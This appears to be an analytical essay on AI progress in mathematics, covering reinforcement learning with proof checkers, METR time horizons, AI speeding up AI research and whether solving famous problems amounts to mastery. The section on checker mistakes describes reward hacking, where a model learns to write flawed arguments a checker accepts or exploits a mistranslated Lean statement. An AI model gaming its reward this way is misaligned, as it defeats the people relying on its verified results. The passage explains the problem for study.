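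Suppose 1 attempt in 1,000 is right. Then 10,000 attempts give about 10 correct proofs. The average mark is 0.001, so each correct proof gets a weight of 0.999 and each failure gets −0.001. The model becomes a little more likely to do whatever those ten attempts did. Once 1 attempt in 100 is right, the next 10,000 attempts give about 100 correct proofs, and learning speeds up.

The method fails on problems that are much too hard. If 1 attempt in a million is right, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of including a correct proof. When every mark is 0, every term in the sum is also 0, and the model learns nothing. It therefore needs problems at every level of difficulty, so that some are always just a little harder than the ones it can already solve.

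People can't supply enough problems, especially once the model is better at mathematics than they are, so Hilton thought automatic problem generation was one of the two ingredients that superhuman mathematics still needed. The problems have to cover most of the mathematics people care about, and their difficulty has to rise in small steps. He thought the language models of 2025 might already be good enough to write them, with careful prompting or some extra training.

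### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose the checker passes every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of the 10,000 attempts, 9,990 are wrong, and about 100 of those get through. The model then learns from 10 correct proofs and about 100 wrong ones, so about 91% of the proofs that training reinforces are wrong.

In general, if a share $p$ of the attempts is right and the checker passes a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the wrong share of what it passes is

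$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+p}.$$

On easy problems, where half the attempts are right, only about 1% of the proofs that the same checker passes are wrong, so it does little harm. Its mistakes matter more on the hard problems that a model has to train on to surpass people. To keep wrong proofs below 10% of those it passes when only 1 attempt in 1,000 is right, the checker can pass no more than about 1 in every 9,000 wrong proofs.

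The figure of 91% would be less alarming if the checker's mistakes were random. A correct proof would still be 100 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so training would on average push the model in the right direction, though noisily. But real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes. If a checker accepts any argument that dismisses the last case as "similar", the model will learn to write such arguments, which researchers call reward hacking, and the share of wrong proofs that the checker accepts will rise above 1%.

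Lean almost eliminates false proofs, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the question somebody meant to ask. If someone translating Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean forgets to say that the numbers must be positive, then $0^3+1^3=1^3$ is a counterexample, and a model can "refute" the theorem in one line. Lean will correctly accept the refutation, and the training will reward the model for finding a mistake in the translation.

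Hilton's other ingredient is therefore reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics. He doubts that purely informal checking can be strict enough for problems beyond human ability, or that a purely formal system could capture mathematicians' sense of which problems are interesting. He thinks translation is basically a coding problem that people find hard largely because it is laborious, and that AI is very good at laborious work.

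### Slow feedback elsewhere

A checker that takes a second per proof can check 10,000 proofs in under three hours. Hilton contrasts mathematics with managing a small business. It might take a year to find out whether a manager's decisions were good, and even then luck would account for some of the result. Ten thousand attempts would need ten thousand businesses, many of which would fail. One reply to Hilton adds that a failed proof does no harm and the model can try again, which is true of very few tasks in the real world.

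Hilton expects progress on such work to continue. Larger models will be better at it, and some of what they learn from checkable tasks will carry over. Where that isn't enough and the work is valuable, companies will eventually pay for slow, expensive feedback. But they would first have to build ways to collect it, while nearly everything needed for superhuman mathematics was already in place. He estimates the resulting lag at two to five years or more.

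Recent progress fits this argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks with less checkable answers may not have seen the same speed-up. But AI companies had also deliberately focused on those two fields. Some of the speed-up may come from that effort, and a similar effort might speed up progress elsewhere.

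### The replies to Hilton

One respondent disputes that mathematics needs formal checking, and guesses that the Olympiad results of 2025 came from teaching AI to check ordinary written proofs more reliably. Mathematicians have mostly checked one another's work this way. If a model can learn to do it, the same skill might work in other fields where checking is fairly easy but nothing like Lean exists, in which case mathematics would be special only because it came first.

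Hilton agreed that formal proofs probably hadn't driven those results, but he suspected that the training had relied on problems with known answers or reference solutions, which unsolved problems lack. The arithmetic above supports this, since a rate of 1 false pass in 9,000 would be hard for a learned checker to achieve. Combining several checkers might achieve it. Two checkers that each pass 1% of wrong proofs would both pass only 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but still 1 in 100 if they made the same mistakes.

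Software is another obvious problem for the view that only mathematics will advance rapidly, because a program can run tests as easily as it can check a proof. A stronger reply is based on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a precise match between proofs and programs. For example, a constructive proof that every list of numbers has a sorted version contains a method for sorting any list. On this view, the correspondence suggests that a superhuman mathematician would be a superhuman programmer almost by definition.

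It would be one only for programs that somebody had specified exactly. The correspondence doesn't help a programmer find out what a customer wants, or decide whether a fast, ugly fix is better than a slow, clean one. Hilton expects AI to be about as good at easily checked software tasks as at mathematics, and to lag on vaguer ones. He thinks most work in the economy is the vaguer kind.

The economy could also change to suit the AI. Some industries may rely on trial and error only because hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years would cost more. If proofs became nearly free, a firm might go through dozens of designs a day for $1,000, when each used to take six months and $50,000. The commenter who makes this point can't name such an industry, but another suggests the design of new proteins, where AI that predicts protein structures has already had a somewhat similar effect.

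The most serious objection concerns something Hilton left out on purpose. His forecast assumes that AI doesn't speed up AI research. One commenter thinks that this assumption "might be doing a lot of the work". An AI that was superhuman at everything cheap to check could write much of the code for AI research and run many of its smaller experiments. The commenter guesses that fully automating research engineering, the building and running of experiments, might make AI progress about three times as fast. Faster progress could then produce systems that are good at everything else. Mastery of checkable tasks would lead to AGI as a cause, even though it didn't entail AGI. (The commenter still accepts Hilton's conclusion as plausible.)

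### How far AI has got with AI research

AI research is partly checkable. Researchers can easily measure whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computation, but they find it much harder to judge which of a hundred untested methods deserves an expensive trial.

The best-known measure of progress on the checkable part is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, introduced in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

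$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 27 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours and 80% of those that take just under 7. The horizon therefore measures tasks by the time a person needs, not by how long the model can work before it fails or how long it takes to finish a task.

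In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The update also included tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hilton predicted this pattern, and it appears within AI research.

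There are two reasons to be careful with the 27-hour horizon. First, a tenfold increase in the horizon isn't always the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Second, it is unclear what horizon an AI would need to replace a programmer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to that point and have looked for other ways to forecast it.

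Real work may be much harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with roughly 12 minutes in OpenAI's own work.

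The gap is probably too large for measurement error to explain, but its exact size means little. Naam got the long horizons by converting scores on Epoch AI's general index, and METR didn't measure them directly. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length.

OpenAI's agents also don't always succeed at work that is easy to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs. But they fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), even though one would expect code to be easier to test than most things.

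### Whether the loop has started

METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

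Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The estimate changed the minds of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is $2^{0.8}\approx 1.74$. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

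The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of these relies on employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, which the forecasters admit may be too optimistic.

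Even if AI is speeding up research now, the effect might not compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links:

- **Better AI does more research work.** Davidson thinks the recent evidence makes this link much stronger than he had believed.
- **More research work means more research overall.** This link could fail because experiments need chips as well as ideas. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing rules out the most pessimistic views, but the shortage could still come later.
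- **More research produces better AI.** Recent progress suggests that a given amount of research now yields somewhat more than he had thought.

Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had expected, but that runaway progress afterwards is "far from inevitable". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

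People still supplied much of the judgement in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's human researchers still set priorities and chose which ideas and results to pursue.

Judgement of this kind may be more checkable than it looks. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, describes a benchmark for research taste in which a model designs experiments to improve some measurable result. The benchmark measures taste by how little computing the model needs to reach that improvement. Todd thinks that checkability is a matter of degree and that AI is only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-check tasks. He also points out that models can be worse at a task and still be improving at it.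 They judge philosophical arguments less well than experts, but on one benchmark the trend since 2023 would bring them level in the first half of 2028.

All of this evidence concerns agents that write code and run experiments, not theorem proving, so it supports a claim about the training method that mathematics and programming share. A system that only proved theorems would have to help in some other way. One reply to Hilton suggests that it might help people build a mathematical theory of why neural networks learn so well, which they could then use to design better ones. That is possible, but work on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, has not required anyone to redesign a language model.

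### How Hilton's forecast has done

Hilton was right that AI would progress quickly in mathematics, but he allowed four to eight years, and AI was solving famous open problems in little more than one. His forecast was still closer than most. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI wouldn't solve a problem like the Millennium ones until about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The commenters under Hilton's post were bolder. One offered to bet, at odds of at least 50%, on superhuman AI mathematicians by the end of 2026. Another quoted a February 2025 scenario in which Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem with an enormous amount of computing, but very little changes outside mathematics. The scenario named the wrong company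 but was otherwise close.

AI has solved problems well beyond Hilton's strict standard, but it hasn't yet shown that it meets the standard reliably. He asked for an answer within a couple of hours to *any* problem that a mathematician could solve in ten years. The Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours, and Alpöge guided Claude for months to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's model made progress on only about one in eleven of its problems in October, though some of the others may be too hard for anyone to solve in ten years.

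His estimate of AI revenue, which he used to judge how soon AI could automate a large part of the economy, was also too low. He wrote that AI companies' revenue in 2025 was around 0.01% of world output, and that OpenAI projected its own revenue would grow tenfold in four years. At that rate, AI revenue would reach 0.1% of world output in 2029 and 1% in 2033. World output is roughly $115 trillion, so these shares are about $12 billion, $115 billion and $1.15 trillion.

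Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion a year in revenue by July 2026, close to the 2029 figure and about three years early. (Hilton described the starting revenue as "tens of billions". If it was $30 billion, the 2029 figure becomes $300 billion, and the companies had reached a third of it.) Even if growth slowed to the rate Hilton assumed, revenue would reach 1% of world output in about 2030.

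The extra money came from Anthropic, whose revenue was about $65 billion a year by September, according to Todd. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

Revenue of 0.1% of world output is still a long way from broad automation, and Hilton has been right so far on this part of the forecast. Todd finds no large effects on economic growth or employment yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. The test covers only one research organisation, and the models may have missed the standard narrowly. But the six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, so a high score was not enough to meet the standard.

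It is unclear how long the gap will last. Hilton expected it to last several years, and doubted that AI would automate more than a few per cent of the economy by 2033. If the AI Futures Project is right, the gap could close before 2028. But that wouldn't test Hilton's forecast, because the gap would close as a result of AI speeding up AI research, which his forecast assumes doesn't happen. If METR's estimate is correct, that assumption was already false at Anthropic by October 2026.

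## Whether solving the hardest problems amounts to mastering mathematics

A proof checker can verify a proof only after somebody has supplied the statement to prove. The famous results of 2026 answer questions that people had already asked, some more than a century earlier, and had long agreed were worth answering. Whether answering them amounts to mastering mathematics depends on how much of the subject consists of finding such questions.

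Truth alone isn't enough to make a statement worth proving. The equation $3141\times 2718=8{,}537{,}238$ is a theorem, and so are infinitely many others like it that nobody has written down. A system that produced only such theorems would contribute nothing to mathematics, even though it was always right.

### The work around a proof

*Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes research as mostly slow grinding. A mathematician works through examples and guesses at lemmas, which are small results that help to prove a bigger one. Trying to prove a lemma often shows why it is wrong, and the mathematician then refines its assumptions or finds a better definition. Anderson contrasts this with the new way, in which someone picks an open problem that a respected mathematician has published, pastes it into a model, adds some encouragement and waits an hour or two. Somebody has already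 done the work of finding a good problem before the model starts.

The proof can even be the easy part. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove". Once the preliminaries are right, the proof takes a few pages of ordinary group theory, and the preliminaries are easier still. But he found creating the paper as a whole exhausting. Giving a model his definitions and asking it for the theorem would leave most of his contribution untested.

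The quintic equation is a more famous case. Schoolchildren learn a formula for the solutions of $ax^2+bx+c=0$, and Italian mathematicians of the Renaissance found formulas for equations of degree three and four. Nobody could find one for degree five. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* is an interview, recorded after the unit-distance disproof, with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. In it, Sanderson gives Joseph-Louis Lagrange much of the credit for the eventual answer, although Lagrange did not find it himself.

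Lagrange saw that the formulas depend on symmetry. The 24 ways to rearrange the four unknowns in $ab+cd$ produce only three different values: $ab+cd$, $ac+bd$ and $ad+bc$. This is why an equation of degree four can be reduced to one of degree three. A similar reduction isn't possible for degree five, because no expression in five unknowns takes only three or four values under all 120 rearrangements.

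About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots exists for equations of degree five. A few years later, Évariste Galois reached the same conclusion by studying how the rearrangements combine. His work began group theory, which became the standard mathematics of symmetry and later proved useful in physics and cryptography.

Suppose a training program had scored the work of Abel, Lagrange and Galois, giving 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. Abel would get 1, and Lagrange would get 0 because he didn't prove anything. Galois would get at most 1, for settling a question that Abel had already settled, and nothing extra for group theory. Human reviewers at the time did no better, since they rejected his papers. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel says it can take a hundred years to verify that a concept like group theory was worth having.

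#### The Fields medallists' letter

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week later it had over 7,000 signatures. The signatories write that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which other mathematicians would spend years simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. They regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They fear that AI companies will mass-produce answers without that understanding, leaving no time for anyone to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work.

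This is a good reason not to treat a solved problem as proof of mastery. Solutions were a reliable sign of insight when only people produced them, but they may not be when a machine reaches them in another way. However, the declaration is mainly about what mathematics is *for*, and it is much weaker evidence about what AI can't do. The signatories even write of "AI-conceived ideas", which they think would never come fully alive unless mathematicians took care of them, so one can accept the whole declaration and still think that models have ideas.

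Some of the replies question whether understanding was ever the standard. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups even though its proof is spread over thousands of pages and several decades, and no individual can fully absorb it. The computational biologist Pachter argues in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026) that mathematicians would have taken better care of students and ideas if they really put understanding first. He may be right about the profession, but a system that produces no understanding isn't a better mathematician just because people sometimes neglect understanding too.

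### What a perfect score would leave untested

Tests of mathematical AI have become much harder over the past three years, and each has come closer to research. But even in the hardest tests, a person still chooses the problem.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in January 2026 that students can train for the International Mathematical Olympiad because its problems need a limited set of techniques, whereas in research you try everything.

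AI's skill was uneven even within the contest. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds but struggled with the two combinatorics problems, which are more like puzzles. Sanderson thinks they would have won gold if one of those two had been another geometry problem. A perfect score now shows that a system can find short, ingenious solutions by known methods, but not what it would do with a question that may have no answer or may be the wrong question.

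**FrontierMath**, Epoch AI's benchmark, consists of several hundred original problems by mathematicians, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to research. Each has a definite answer, usually a number, so a program can check it. By October 2025, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that they could solve less than 70%. By September 2026 the score was 94%, according to Todd's review of AI forecasts.

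A number can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Put $n$ points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, so that no three lines cross at the same place inside. With 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the lines cut the disc into 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. Somebody who guesses that the number always doubles will correctly answer 16 for five points. For six points the guess is 32, but the true number is 31, because the formula is

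$$1+\binom{n}{2}+\binom{n}{4}.$$

FrontierMath's problem-writers choose answers that are hard to guess, but the grading program still checks only the answer. A model with a perfect score could be poor at writing proofs and might never have thought of a problem worth adding to the benchmark.

For the First Proof challenge, mathematicians took ten questions that called for proofs from their own unpublished research and gave entrants a week to have their models answer them. The models had varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine, and may have solved as many as eight if partial solutions count. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the mathematicians soon began a second round.

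First Proof's questions were lemmas of the kind a researcher needs on the way to a theorem. This makes the test realistic, since proving lemmas takes up much of a mathematician's time. But someone had already seen that each lemma would be useful and proved it, so the entrants knew that an answer existed. A model could solve all ten questions without being able to divide a large problem into useful lemmas.

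A model's attempts at **open problems** are harder to mark because nobody knows the answers. One solution is to use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Refuting the Jacobian conjecture was such a problem. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if a map defined by polynomials has the same non-zero determinant everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo it. Checking a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. AI found a counterexample by combining some kind of learned intuition with a large computer search, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*.

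Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a benchmark of 50 problems whose solutions programs can check in this way. Mathematicians sort the problems by importance. One problem in the top category, "Breakthrough", is to find an algorithm that decides whether a given knot has unknotting number one, meaning that you can untie it by passing the string through itself just once.

But according to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement, which no short calculation can check. Its benchmark therefore uses Lean to check proofs. It has 68 important problems of Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, and a system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. A perfect score would be an extraordinary achievement, but the benchmark doesn't test the ability to ask good questions, which is partly why Erdős is famous.

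### How many problems fell

Until the autumn it was hard to say how often AI succeeded, because companies tended to announce successes without giving the number of attempts. OpenAI released ten new results around the start of August and said each cost under $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

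The release of October 6 finally came with a denominator, about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of its 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. This gives roughly the following breakdown:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 234 | 6% |
| Special cases only | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 38 | 1% |
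| No reported result | 3,628 | 91% |

The headline rate of 9% is therefore closer to 6% if only full solutions count. In the first few days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They also mention a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, so the rate probably depends heavily on which problems a company chooses and how much computing it uses on them.

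A 6% success rate on open problems is a much better result than 6% on an exam. No mathematician could fully solve 234 of them in a lifetime, let alone for a few hundred dollars each. The rate still matters because anyone who has seen only the successes might conclude that a model can settle any problem it tries, when in October it usually failed.

The successes included 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, by Leech and colleagues' count. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) compiles this ranking by asking language models to compare problems in pairs and combining their judgements, so it isn't a consensus of experts. Still, the 18% success rate on these problems, twice the overall rate, suggests that the October model was at least as good at important problems as at others.

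*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, rather than by a model's opinion of their importance, and checked which had been resolved. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months up to December 2026. This was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

Older data give an idea of how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures from Wikipedia and estimated that notable ones had a half-life of about 100 years, so half of those open at any time would still be open a century later. At that rate, the expected number of solutions among 100 problems in half a year is

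$$100\left(1-2^{-0.5/100}\right)\approx 0.35.$$

The actual number was about 90 times as high. The ratio is approximate because the two lists contain different problems, but no plausible correction would make 32 a normal number.

djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. The October release, at 21%, fits this.

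Both counts measure how well AI answers questions that mathematicians have already made famous. A problem gets onto djbinder's list because hundreds of people thought it worth mentioning. Such a list could not have included group theory before someone invented it.

### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

The best reply is that hard problems are hard because existing ideas don't solve them, so someone who proves a famous conjecture usually has to invent something. On this view, posing problems and solving them are much less separate than they seem, because a long proof requires the prover to pose many smaller questions.

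The October papers provide some support for this. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that all 372 contain "clever new ideas", and he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood these ideas could do many new things with them. Roman Sauer, whose reaction appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), calls two of the solutions "deeply creative". But he also recognised his own favourite trick in both, which is to replace a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He says the two problems "could not be farther apart", so the model was creative in where it used Sauer's idea rather than in coming up with a new one.

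The release's most celebrated result is harder to classify. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in any strip of fixed width beside the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them. OpenAI's model proved there are none with real part above 7/8. The number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proof includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by striking out multiples of smaller numbers. Yet its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote the opinion that its originality is "nothing much".

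Four other papers in the release cite this result, and mathematicians outside OpenAI have already built on it. The model's solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release. This is a little like how a theory grows, with each result making the next one possible, although people still posed the main questions.

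Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, expects language models to make large gains wherever a field has what he calls "algebraicness", roughly, structure that one can work through with known operations. He regards such gains as only weak evidence of general intelligence, but would treat it as fairly strong evidence if a system produced mathematical concepts from scratch. He also warns against judging a category by its easiest members. "Doing mathematics research" covers both routine lemmas and group theory, so success at some of it doesn't imply success at the rest.

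By that distinction, using Sauer's trick in a new place is mostly chewing, and the new sieve is somewhere in between. Benson-Tilsen admits that his own test could be too easy, because there may be many new concepts that interest mathematicians but take little general intelligence to find. He would be much more surprised if mathematicians began to take many concepts directly from models' reasoning and build further theory on them.

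Sanderson draws a similar distinction by comparing bodies of theory to mountains. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required two of them, one about elliptic curves and one about modular forms, and mathematicians had to build both before anyone could ask how they were connected. Because models can draw on nearly every field, he expected them to be good at building bridges between existing mountains.

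He thought a bridge might be enough for the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery once worked out a formula for how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced:

$$1-\left(\frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi u}\right)^2.$$

In a chance conversation with him, the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised it from random matrices, which physicists use to study the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A model that knows both subjects wouldn't have needed the conversation to make the connection. Sanderson added that if the proof required a new mountain instead, he would expect a system that could build it to also have large effects on the rest of the economy.

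What people have reported about the actual proof sounds more like a bridge, since Alpöge steered Claude towards a setting in which two ideas might work together. It is too early to be sure. Alpöge's announcement takes up only four pages, as Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes, and the rest is in the Lean code. That code could contain a concept that mathematicians will teach in fifty years, but somebody would have to find it and recognise its value. (Lagrange's idea needed about fifty years and two very gifted readers, and he wrote in ordinary French.)

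#### The gaps that closed

People have often been wrong about what AI couldn't do in mathematics. In January 2026, Litt told Epoch AI that the hardest problems AI could solve were about as hard as an easy or medium Olympiad problem, and that models hadn't really succeeded on problems that required creativity. He found them strong at inequalities and optimisation but weak at algebraic geometry and number theory. Four months later, OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory to disprove the unit-distance conjecture.

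In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had solved no problems in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's open-problems benchmark. The Navier–Stokes announcement came the next month. Patel had once wondered why models that knew so much never connected two distant facts to make a discovery. When he asked Sanderson which ability would be impressive next, Patel admitted he was "totally moving the goalpost".

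The gaps that have already closed are good evidence that AI will solve still harder problems. The gap in posing problems and building theories may close too, but the record is weaker evidence for that, because the earlier gaps were all in solving problems, where developers can tell when a model has succeeded. Patel points out that there is no fundamental difference between a benchmark and a training environment. If nobody can score conjectures and definitions, nobody can easily train a model to produce better ones with current methods.

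Litt also gives an argument for the other side in his interview. He doesn't think there is a sharp boundary between applying a known technique and inventing a new one, because a new technique may just be a hundred old things put together. He very rarely has a brilliant idea that solves a problem at once, and usually has to spend months on the problem. He isn't sure time is the only ingredient, but if it is, a model that could work on a problem for the equivalent of many months would start to produce theories without anyone training it to. In January no model could do any task that takes a person six months, and Litt considered this the main obstacle to good research in mathematics and everywhere else.

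### What would count as AGI in mathematics

The answer depends on which mathematicians AI has to match. Sanderson quotes a saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures and the greatest come up with definitions. If AGI in mathematics means doing what the greatest do, almost no human mathematician would qualify either, since most never create anything like group theory. Litt describes a large body of "workmanlike" research, in which people work through interesting examples and occasionally notice something important.

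A fairer standard is an ordinary research mathematician working without a supervisor. They choose a question that colleagues find worthwhile, define whatever concepts it requires, drop the question if it proves unproductive, and write up the result so that others can use it. A system that did this across most of mathematics would be an AGI in mathematics even if it never founded a new field.

AI already does some of this work. The December 2025 paper *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* presents an inequality "discovered and proved in collaboration with AI". The AlphaEvolve program that built higher-dimensional cubes inside a well-known structure also led to something nobody had asked for. In both cases, though, a person was involved in the discovery, and the human and AI contributions are difficult to separate.

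Epoch AI has met the same difficulty with its benchmark, which counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* describes a solution that failed this standard because one of its human authors thought it "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between human and AI reasoning. Another said that some of the most important decisions were clearly human mathematical judgements. If credit is this hard to assign for a proof, it will be even harder to assign for a question or a definition.

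Sanderson doubts that any benchmark will settle the matter. OpenAI could announce that its model had disproved a famous conjecture, but a headline saying that a model had come up with a really good one would convince nobody. He expects to notice the change when mathematicians start saying that a model helped them decide what their field should study next. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging help from AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% of new preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures don't show whether AI chose any of the questions.

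A more direct test would be to give a system a whole subfield instead of a specific problem, and have it choose its own question and write a paper. Specialists would then compare the paper with human ones without knowing which was which. Their first impressions could be wrong, as the French academy's were about Galois, so testers would also have to count how many mathematicians were using the new concepts a few years later. This would be slow, but much quicker than waiting a century.

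A shortage of open problems may force a rougher version of the test. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warned that people are now using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. If models go on solving good problems faster than people can think of new ones, the supply will run short unless models start to provide problems too. *The Second Machine Turn* (2025) asked whether AI might match people at conjecture, proof and theory-building within a year or two. AI has already proved many of the results that people most wanted settled. The most telling evidence of its ability at conjecture and theory-building would be specialists setting aside their own questions to work on a model's.

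## Whether training in mathematics improves other abilities

To test whether training a model on mathematics also makes it better at programming, science or planning, researchers compare the model with a copy that they have trained further on mathematics alone. They can't answer this by comparing published models, because those differ in too many other ways.

University groups can afford to run such experiments only on small models that anyone can download, usually with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they mostly use problems with known answers. The models that produced the proofs of 2026 are far stronger.

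### Practice and imitation

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which first compared more than 20 downloadable models tuned for reasoning. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved as much on the other tests, and some had got worse at them.

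To measure this, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each group $g$ of $n_g$ tests, they average the relative gains over the original model, then divide by the same average for mathematics:

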